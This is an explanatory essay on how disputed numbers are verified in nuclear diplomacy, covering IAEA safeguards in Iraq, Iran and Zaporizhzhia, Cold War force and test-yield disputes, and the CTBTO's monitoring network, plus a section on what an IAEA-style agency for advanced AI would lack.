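Every country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under it, the country declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then check the declaration much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 90 kg left, but inspectors measure 88 kg. The missing 2 kg may be stuck in the pipes, may have been stolen, or may be a measurement error. The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that bombs need) in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium.

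An error of 2 kg is well below the 8 kg of plutonium counted as one bomb's worth, but errors grow with the size of the plant. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measuring error comes to 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore use seals, cameras and samples as well as the accounts. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because a laboratory can tell from a few particles how far someone has enriched uranium, sometimes years after the equipment has gone.

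These checks work only for material that inspectors know about. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre they visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit other places at short notice. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

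The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) sets three aims in countries with comprehensive agreements: to detect diversion of declared material, secret production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The IAEA offers "credible assurance" on these points but says it cannot give absolute assurance.

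Some countries accept much less inspection, and the strongest nuclear states accept the least. India, Pakistan and Israel allow inspection only of particular facilities and materials. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) make "voluntary offers", listing facilities from which the IAEA chooses where to inspect material. The IAEA does not inspect their weapons, so it cannot check SIPRI's estimate of China's warheads.

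Inspectors establish how much uranium there is and report to the director general, currently Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who reports to a Board of Governors made up of 35 countries. Some of these governments are enemies, and the United States, Russia and China always have seats in practice. The Board votes on what follows from the inspectors' findings. It can find by majority vote that a country has broken its agreement, and can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

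### Intelligence from member states

The IAEA has no spies or satellites, but its members can give it satellite images, intercepted messages and stolen documents. Its staff compare this material with inspectors' findings, commercial images, trade records and information from other countries, then ask the accused country to explain. The country that supplied a document sometimes refuses to let the IAEA show it to the accused country, which then has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence.

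Many members with no secret programme dislike this arrangement too. In *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the IAEA described how it judges a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one facility at a time. Governments raised so many questions that the IAEA held six technical meetings the next year and wrote a supplementary document to answer them. Russia was among the sharpest critics, partly because it feared that Western intelligence would decide which countries got closer inspection. In September 2014, Brazil proposed that the annual conference emphasize inspection "in strict accordance with" each country's agreement (IAEA, 2014).

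Members also worry about leaks of confidential information. The Group of Non-Aligned States, which includes many developing countries, complained of "undesirable incidents of leaks" and asked the IAEA to protect confidential data much better. The group does accept inspections. In *Verification* (2014), it reaffirmed that non-nuclear states undertake to accept safeguards, but for the "exclusive purpose" of checking that they keep their treaty obligations. These complaints concern what David Cash and colleagues call legitimacy.

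### The forged Niger letters

In January 2003 President George W. Bush, citing the British government, told Congress that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. The letters behind the claim seemed to show Niger agreeing to sell Iraq several tons of uranium. The IAEA asked for the evidence, and the United States handed over the letters in February. VOA reported that IAEA staff compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier.

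On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic (CNN, *Transcript of ElBaradei's U.N. presentation*, 2003). He added that inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The Bush administration had said that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but the IAEA's experts thought they were for rockets.

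Within four days, the CIA privately accepted that the letters were fakes. It wrote in an internal note, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), which it declassified in 2019, that it did "not dispute" ElBaradei's conclusion. It also recorded that the United States had told the IAEA it could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims. The CIA did not say, however, that Iraq had never looked for uranium.

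Senior American officials conceded nothing in public before the invasion. At the same Security Council meeting, Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim about the tubes after ElBaradei had rejected it, Democracy Now! reported. On 16 March, in the week the invasion began, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The White House and the CIA's director, George Tenet, did not admit until July that the uranium claim should not have been in Bush's speech. American search teams later found no revived nuclear programme. In 2005 Washington tried and failed to stop ElBaradei getting a third term.

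Washington accepted the IAEA's examination of the letters, rejected its conclusion about Iraq and then opposed its director. A government in Tehran or Beijing could find this somewhat reassuring, since the IAEA had contradicted the United States, which pays the largest share of the agency's budget, weeks before a war. The episode should also have made the IAEA more believable when it later agreed with Washington, because the agency had shown that it was willing to disagree.

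Once the United States controlled Iraq, it mostly used its own teams for verification, and the IAEA's legal powers had little effect. According to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*, ElBaradei reminded the Council that only the IAEA had legal authority to verify Iraq's nuclear status.

### Iran before the strikes

The dispute over Iran began with intelligence that the IAEA could not easily test. In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, that described work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries, which was not an absurd claim given that the Niger letters had been forged. The IAEA could not give Iran copies of many of the documents.

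The IAEA built its case against Iran slowly. In 2011, under ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, it reported that more than ten countries had given it information, which it considered credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort towards a nuclear weapon until 2003 and had continued some of the work afterwards. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009.

In 2018 Israeli agents stole a nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared it with the IAEA. Israel was not neutral, but IAEA inspectors took samples and found uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared. Iran suggested sabotage as one explanation. The particles were much harder to dismiss than a document because the IAEA had collected them itself.

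On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in breach of its agreement. Russia and China voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. Iranian officials accused Grossi and the IAEA of giving the attackers a pretext. When Grossi then said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, Iran's foreign ministry cited the remark and complained that he had made it too late.

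### Iran after the strikes

Iran suspended its cooperation in July 2025. Grossi negotiated with Tehran through the summer, as he told the Board in September (Grossi, 2025). In November he reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025), but they have not re-entered the bombed ones.

Iran accused the IAEA of bias, but at the November 2025 Board meeting its ambassador, Reza Najafi, cited the agency's own report in Iran's defence. He argued in his *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025) that the report "clearly indicates" that the breakdown resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and in June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the conflict was harming the whole inspection system (IAEA, 2026).

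The IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg, the figure at the centre of the dispute. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which is consistent with Grossi's warning that it could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They also do not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is, because the first strikes came on the day they were due to visit.

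In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that they told the Board the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the stock. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors rely on earlier figures. If the record is broken, they have to find and measure everything again. The only inspections that quarter were at the Bushehr power station.

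Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran does not deny having obligations, but in September it called normal inspections under attack "materially impracticable" (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). Najafi said in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran promises to resume cooperation when conditions permit.

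Iran has also raised the question of who sees its data. The Associated Press reported that Iran wrote to the IAEA about the need for confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The concern may be a convenient reason to resist inspections, but a list of nuclear sites is useful to anyone planning to bomb them.

Iran has mostly attacked the IAEA's inferences and Grossi himself, and does not seem to have published its own figure for the stock. Russia and China voted against the finding of a breach but apparently did not dispute the IAEA's figure. The Western powers accept the figure, the finding and Grossi's demands. Nearly everyone accepted the measurement in June 2025, but it is now 17 months old, and nobody outside Iran can say whether it is still right.

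### The Zaporizhzhia plant

Russia has controlled the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine since March 2022, and the IAEA has kept staff there since September 2022. The plant's six reactors are shut down but still need outside power for cooling. On 8 November 2026 the plant lost all outside power for the 27th time in the war, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). An event like this is easy to report because IAEA staff are on site and neither side gains much from denying it.

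On 18 August 2026 a drone exploded at a bus stop used by staff of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Xinhua's *IAEA condemns attack targeting Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff* (2026) relayed the IAEA's account of 16 casualties, including one death, without challenging it. The IAEA got these details from the plant's director, who works under Russian control. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi called on the commanders responsible to stop but did not say which side they were on.

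He was equally silent in November, when drones killed another worker at the plant and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, blamed Ukraine. *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (Katola, 2026) noted that the IAEA's record then listed three staff deaths since 29 October, one of them only alleged by Russian officials.

Moscow objects to this silence. In September the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Grossi's latest report politically biased, according to Sputnik Serbia's *Запад лаже о Запорошкој нуклеарки* (2026). She said Grossi had ignored what she called the fact that the plant belongs to Russia, avoided blaming Kyiv for the attacks and left out a visit to the plant that had fallen through in August. None of these complaints is about a measurement, and Zakharova herself relied on the report's finding that conditions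 at the plant had seriously deteriorated.

Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said Grossi was cautious because he did not want to spoil relations with Kyiv and the West (RIA Novosti's *Ульянов объяснил, почему Гросси не обвиняет Украину в ударах по ЗАЭС*, 2026). Grossi's own explanation was that the IAEA had to stay impartial and stick to its technical mission (RT's *Гросси назвал принципиальным сохранение беспристрастности МАГАТЭ по ЗАЭС*, 2026). A third explanation, which could be true alongside the other two, is that IAEA staff depend on Russia, which controls the gates, for access to the plant.

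Ukraine has had more reason to value the inspectors. In October 2022 Russia accused it of preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that spreads radioactive material. Ukraine invited the IAEA to the sites Russia had named, and the inspectors found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. An accused country with nothing to hide can gain a lot from inspection by an agency that its accuser has already accepted by being a member.

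On 16 November 2026, Grossi angered Ukraine by proposing Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, as one of his deputies. Ukraine had imposed sanctions on Ferapontov for helping to legitimise the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The regulator has issued Russian licences for three of its reactors (Digges, 2026, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*). The European Union regretted the choice, and Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, warned of "a serious blow to the Agency's credibility".

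Grossi replied that he was appointing a person, not a country, and that a Russian had held the post before. The previous Russian holder had been suspended over a book he published under a pseudonym. Grossi has a point about the job, because Ferapontov will run the department of nuclear energy, which does not carry out safeguards inspections. The appointment may still make Ukraine doubt the IAEA's fairness, even if every reading from the plant stays accurate.

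Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, went further, accusing the IAEA in comments to Digges of "practical non-intervention" when Russian troops seized nuclear sites. Britain has been more satisfied with the agency. *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (Kitsell, 2025), its statement to the Board, focuses on incidents from Grossi's report, such as a strike on a substation that cut power to the cover over Chornobyl's ruined reactor for three hours.

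Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that the IAEA is neutral, since an agency can anger both sides and still be wrong. Better evidence is that Moscow, Kyiv and London all use its description of events at the plant. Grossi may have kept that agreement partly by not saying who fired, the point they would dispute most.

### The IAEA and SIPRI compared

| | IAEA | SIPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Inspections, as far as each country's agreement allows | Open sources, with no right to inspect |
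| Money | Contributions that members owe, more than €400 million a year | A Swedish grant for about a quarter, project funding for most of the rest |
| Governance | 35 governments, including the United States, Russia and China | Eight individuals, none from Russia or China |
| Speed | Reports to the Board every quarter, and same-day reports in a crisis | Yearly figures |
| What outsiders can check | Little, because many reports and most data are confidential | Much of the calculation |
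| Pressure from governments | Refused access, hostile votes, fights over money and posts | Mostly criticism |

The IAEA's best figures are far more accurate than SIPRI's because its inspectors have physical access. An inspector in Iran could once weigh a cylinder of uranium, while SIPRI had to guess how much of China's undisclosed science budget was military. But a government can end the IAEA's access in a day, a risk SIPRI doesn't face because it doesn't need a government's permission to make its estimates.

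SIPRI is more open than the IAEA because it publishes its methods. Outsiders learn much of what they know about Iran's stockpile from confidential IAEA reports that diplomats show to journalists, and they have to take the inspectors' word for the measurements. Governments on the Board can question the staff, which probably makes the IAEA more credible to them than to the public.

Sharing control has given the IAEA legitimacy, but it has also given governments more ways to pressure the agency. In November 2026 Grossi, its director, was campaigning to become UN secretary-general, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto candidates for that post. Sybiha mentioned the campaign when he asked for impartiality. There is no proof that it influenced the choice of Ferapontov, but because any of the three governments could block Grossi, each had reason to wonder what he had promised the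 other two.

### What an IAEA for AI would lack

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued in *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. They imagined a body that could inspect systems and require audits, and thought tracking compute and energy use would help. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, disagreed in *Why the IAEA Model May Not Be Best for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published that year in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

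An AI inspectorate would have no declarations to check. No treaty obliges a country to list its AI chips, and many governments could not if asked, because private companies own the chips and rent them out across borders. Inspectors would have to start from outside estimates, some as uncertain as Epoch AI's figure for chips smuggled into China. The nuclear system also began without a full inventory. The IAEA opened in 1957, comprehensive safeguards agreements followed in the 1970s, and Iraq's deception later led to the Additional Protocol.

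Counting chips may in some ways be easier than counting uranium. Only a few companies make the best chips, they keep sales records, and a large cluster needs a building and a power supply that satellites can see. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips need be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. He recommended building an incomplete system early and closing its gaps when governments became willing. The IAEA's system developed in much this way, though governments closed its largest gap only after the discovery of a secret bomb programme.

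The deeper difficulty is that a chip's danger depends on what it is used for. An instrument can distinguish uranium enriched to 4.5%, which fuels power stations, from uranium enriched to 90%, which is used in bombs. But the same chips can train a translation system or a tool for breaking into banks, and they look identical afterwards. Computation also leaves no physical traces like the dust inspectors collect from walls at nuclear sites, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can move it abroad in an afternoon.

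Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a substitute for the dust that IAEA inspectors sample. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check whether the record matched the snapshots. This would require chips with the right software and some way to stop inspectors learning trade secrets, and it would only cover chips that inspectors knew about.

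Any limit on AI chips would also go out of date, whereas a bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did in 1970. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 3,000 within five years to block the same ability. Each cut would need new negotiations or a technical body with the power to make it. Rivals would have to trust that body's measurements of progress as well as its count of chips.

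Consent may be the hardest part of the IAEA system to copy. Non-nuclear countries accepted inspection partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament from the countries that already had nuclear weapons. It is unclear what the United States or China would accept in exchange for letting foreigners into its best data centres. Iran's experience would discourage them, because attackers bombed sites that Iran had declared and inspectors had visited. A list of the largest AI clusters could also serve as a target list.

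The United States and China already have agreements with the IAEA, which is somewhat encouraging, but those agreements are voluntary. An AI agency on the same terms could inspect data centres in Malaysia thoroughly, but in the United States and China it would see only what the two governments chose to show it. Washington and Moscow let foreign inspectors count their missiles under bilateral treaties, in which each side inspected the other.

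## Soviet and American force counts and seismic measurements

Inspections of that kind came late in the Cold War. Until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly had to judge each other's forces from outside. They still spent two decades negotiating over numbers of missiles, soldiers and kilotons, and each time had to decide whose numbers to use.

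### The agreed count of missiles

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, American delegates brought figures for both countries' weapons, based largely on satellite photographs. The Soviet delegates brought none, and negotiators used American names for Soviet missiles, such as "SS-9". According to a much-told story from the early sessions, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov took an American aside and asked him not to go into such detail in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know it.

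The first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) but did not give the number. American officials put the Soviet total at about 1,618, and Moscow neither confirmed nor corrected this figure. A freeze can work without an agreed total, because satellites only have to show whether anyone is digging new silos.

SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limited each country to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers at first, and to 2,250 from January 1981. Because the ceilings were equal, negotiators needed totals for each side. The Americans wanted both sides to sign a common list of what each had, and the Soviet Union eventually supplied its own figures. One Soviet negotiator reportedly joked that this had repealed four hundred years of Russian history. Both governments signed the data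 along with the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979.

| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Cuts needed to reach 2,250 | 33 | 254 |

By its own count, the Soviet Union had to give up nearly eight times as many weapons as the United States. Although this seemed to be an admission against Soviet interests, it told Washington little, because American satellites had already counted the silos and submarines and the Americans would have caught a false figure. They did gain a commitment, since Moscow could not later claim to have started from a different number.

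The negotiators also chose things a satellite could count. They limited launchers because a silo, unlike a missile, could not be hidden in a shed. Photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators counted every launcher of a type built for multiple-warhead missiles as if it held such a missile. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, launchers for single-warhead missiles looked much like those for multiple-warhead missiles. Moscow agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers, accepting a number it thought too high in return for a rule both sides could check.

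The two governments planned to update the list at each regular session of their joint commission, according to the text in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*. The treaty never came into force, because the Senate stopped considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

### The missing soldiers in Vienna

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna in October 1973 to cut the armies facing each other in Central Europe. Delegates from 12 NATO countries and seven Warsaw Pact countries met every week (Brady 1981, *Negotiating European Security*). The talks continued until February 1989, but the two sides never agreed how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had.

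NATO wanted each side to reduce its ground troops in the area to about 700,000. It had about 791,000 and estimated that the Warsaw Pact had roughly 960,000. CIA (1976) briefing notes also gave the Pact about 20% more ground troops than NATO. In June 1976 the Eastern delegations reported that the Pact had 805,000, which would have made the two sides almost equal.

The size of the Pact's cut depended on which count was right. NATO would have had to withdraw about 91,000 soldiers in either case, while the Pact would have had to withdraw 260,000 by the Western count but only 105,000 by its own. In 1978 the East accepted the principle of equal ceilings, but the two sides still disagreed by about 155,000 on how many soldiers the Pact had.

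Because Western analysts could not count soldiers from above, they identified the units in the area, estimated how many people each had at full strength, and then judged how close each was to full strength. If analysts assumed that 50 divisions, each with 12,000 soldiers at full strength, were 90% full when they were really 75% full, their total would be 90,000 too high, even if they had located every division correctly.

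American agencies revised such assumptions during the talks. In May 1974, the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency raised their estimate of Soviet tanks in the area by about 500 (CIA and DIA 1974). They had assumed that only some divisions had received extra tanks, but now believed that nearly all had. Their memorandum was part of an effort to improve the data on Warsaw Pact manpower for the talks. Manpower was the main "currency" of the proposed cuts, according to the CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks*, and NATO's members had to agree on an estimate before presenting it to the East.

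Some of the gap may have come from differences in definition. Eastern armies used soldiers for construction and other work that civilians did in the West, and the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether to count them. Western delegates asked for the Eastern total broken down by unit, which would have shown where the counts differed. The East supplied only broad categories, so nobody could tell whether the gap reflected an honest difference in definition or a lie.

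Bluth, a historian of Cold War strategy, later found from Eastern archives that the Eastern side's approach to the dispute was meant to preserve its advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. If the Eastern governments had believed their own figures, which showed parity, they would have had little advantage in numbers of soldiers to preserve, although they might have been thinking of their tanks. Bluth also found that Soviet military leaders thought the balance was shifting towards the West in the 1980s, so they may have felt weaker than NATO supposed.

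In December 1985 NATO offered to make a small first cut in forces without agreement on the data, provided that inspectors could check the forces that remained. The East would not accept inspections on that scale. By then, the East also could not have accepted the Western count without admitting that its own figures had been wrong for nine years.

Under Mikhail Gorbachev, Moscow lost patience with disputes over force counts. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said in January 1989 that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. Later that month the Warsaw Pact published its own count of both alliances' forces in Europe. The Pact again claimed rough parity overall, but it reported about 59,500 tanks of its own and 30,700 for NATO. It thus admitted to more tanks than the 51,500 in NATO's estimate, published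 two months earlier, though it also credited NATO with nearly twice as many as NATO counted for itself.

Gorbachev had already announced that he would cut 500,000 soldiers from the Soviet army and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which made the old argument over 155,000 less important. New talks on conventional forces began in March 1989 and produced a treaty in November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, but not soldiers, and required detailed declarations and inspections.

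The SALT negotiators agreed on their data mainly because each side could check the other's figures before signing. At the troop talks in Vienna, the West could not check the Eastern figure, the East would not let anyone try, and each additional soldier the East admitted to having was one more it would have to withdraw. Good relations do not explain the difference, because the Soviet Union signed the missile data in Vienna in 1979 while it was refusing to break down its troop figures at the talks there.

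### How big was the explosion?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive power of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. A 1963 treaty had banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests of any size legal. A Soviet participant recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that both countries had kept testing intensively underground, as had Britain, France and China.

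The Senate did not ratify the 1974 treaty for 16 years, largely because of a dispute over measurement. Michael Krepon, an American arms-control specialist, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that the treaty was "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating". American seismometers had recorded tests near Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, that seemed well above the treaty's limit, and the Reagan administration declared that the Soviet Union had probably violated it.

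Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from its magnitude, using a formula that they fit to tests of known size:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

In the formula m = a + b log₁₀ Y, m is the seismic magnitude of an explosion and Y is its yield in kilotons. The constant b is usually about 0.75, so a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.75 to the magnitude. The constant a depends on the rock. American scientists knew it well for Nevada, where they had the true yields of hundreds of tests, but Nevada lies above hot, soft rock that absorbs seismic waves. The rock under eastern Kazakhstan is older and colder, and waves pass through it more easily. An explosion there therefore registers a higher magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada. The middle of the published estimates for this difference is about 0.35.

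An analyst who used Nevada's constant for a Soviet test would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or 2.9. A test of exactly 150 kilotons would appear to be about 440 kilotons. The overestimate grows quickly with the bias, from 2.2 times at 0.25 to four times at 0.45. Two competent seismologists could therefore disagree about whether the same recording showed that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

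American opinion had begun to shift before any American instrument reached Kazakhstan. In early 1986 the CIA changed its method for estimating Soviet yields, which lowered the estimates. But the correction still relied on indirect evidence about the rock, and critics of the treaty could argue that it excused Soviet cheating.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) stated that the project was meant to show that verification was "not an obstacle" to a ban on testing. The group also wanted data that would improve estimates of yield under the 150-kiloton limit.

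*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, dates the first Kazakh station to 9 July, only six weeks after the signing. Researchers from three American universities set it up. Six of the paper's co-authors were Soviet, so the two sides published a joint account of the work as well as sharing the instruments.

The project was private on the American side, but the Soviet government backed it. On the day the first station began work, the Soviet leadership formally approved a memo from the foreign minister, the defence minister, the minister in charge of building nuclear weapons and a deputy head of the KGB, among others. In the decision, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the leadership told Soviet diplomats to inform Washington that their government supported the scientists' agreement. The Soviet Union had stopped testing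 the year before and wanted the United States to do the same, so it had a political reason to show that a ban could be checked. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and had no such reason.

Yevgeny Velikhov, the Soviet academy's vice-president, called the work a joint effort to show that a complete ban could be verified, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, expected Soviet scientists in Nevada by November.

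When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had the instruments at the Kazakh stations switched off during its tests, so the stations never measured the explosions in dispute. They could still record earthquakes and distant blasts, which showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves. In September 1987, 14 American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region to find out how sensitive the stations were and how far high-frequency waves travelled.

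The two governments then measured nuclear tests together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists took instruments to a test in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans took theirs to one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how strong the explosion was. This measurement does not depend on how well the rock carries seismic waves over long distances.

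One independently measured explosion is enough to test the seismic formula. The two sides had planned yields between 100 and 150 kilotons, and the Soviet test registered a magnitude of about 6.0. If b is 0.75, a is between about 4.4 and 4.5 for Semipalatinsk. With Nevada's value of a, about 4.1, the same magnitude would have implied a yield of about 340 kilotons, more than twice the legal limit, for a test that American scientists had measured at the site.

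In 1990 the two governments added new procedures to the treaty, including measurements at each other's test sites, and it came into force that December. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1992) found that the talks had led to changed positions on whether the Soviet Union had complied. This was a real concession by Washington because its accusation against the Soviet Union had been official policy, but the Cold War was ending and the charge was no longer of much use.

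Russian writers give the scientists most of the credit. In a Russian history of the joint project, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that it got the talks moving by showing that the allegations of Soviet breaches were mistaken. The project did prove that American instruments could work near a Soviet test site. But the CIA had begun to revise its method before the first station opened, and only the governments' experiment measured a nuclear explosion directly. It is therefore hard to separate the NRDC's contribution to the change from those of the CIA and the governments' experiment.

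### A network that belongs to everyone

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extended this sort of arrangement worldwide. Its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a network that monitors the ground, sea and air for explosions and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The CTBTO (2026) counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Host countries operate the stations, which send their data to a centre in Vienna. All member governments can receive the data, so a government that doubts the CTBTO's reading of a signal can do its own analysis. By contrast, most of what IAEA inspectors collect is confidential.

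The treaty is not in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until it enters into force, the CTBTO can monitor for nuclear tests but cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event. It is already practising inspections. In November 2026 its head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were staging a mock inspection in Namibia.

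China hosts some of the stations and has a national data centre, the CTBTO reported. In 2020 the State Department complained that China had blocked the organisation's access to data from its seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM. Any network has this weakness if the monitored governments run its stations. Stations in neighbouring countries reduce the problem, because the testing country cannot switch them off.

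The network can identify an explosion anywhere with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It may also detect smaller explosions, but too faintly for the CTBTO to identify their cause.

### 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of breaking the test ban. DiNanno also said that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes and had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock.

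The CTBTO replied the same day. Floyd said that its network had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test on that date, and that later analysis had not changed this. He added that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

On 11 February Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, said that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the ministry's account, he did not mention the threshold. He also accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. His suspicion was reasonable, since President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others.

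Li's conclusion went much further than the evidence, because the network would probably have missed a small, decoupled test. Suppose, for illustration, that the network would find nothing suspicious 99% of the time if there had been no test, and 95% of the time after a small, decoupled one. An official who thought the accusation was 50% likely to be true should then lower that only to 49% after Floyd's first statement.

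On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the event as 9:18 GMT and its magnitude as about 2.75. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded the signal. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion.

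Floyd then issued a second statement, saying that at 9:18 the CTBTO had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart in the Lop Nur region of Xinjiang, where China used to test its weapons. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not show their cause. The statement helped neither government much. It confirmed that something had happened at the time Yeaw gave, which Li's account had left out, but it did not support Yeaw's confidence about the cause.

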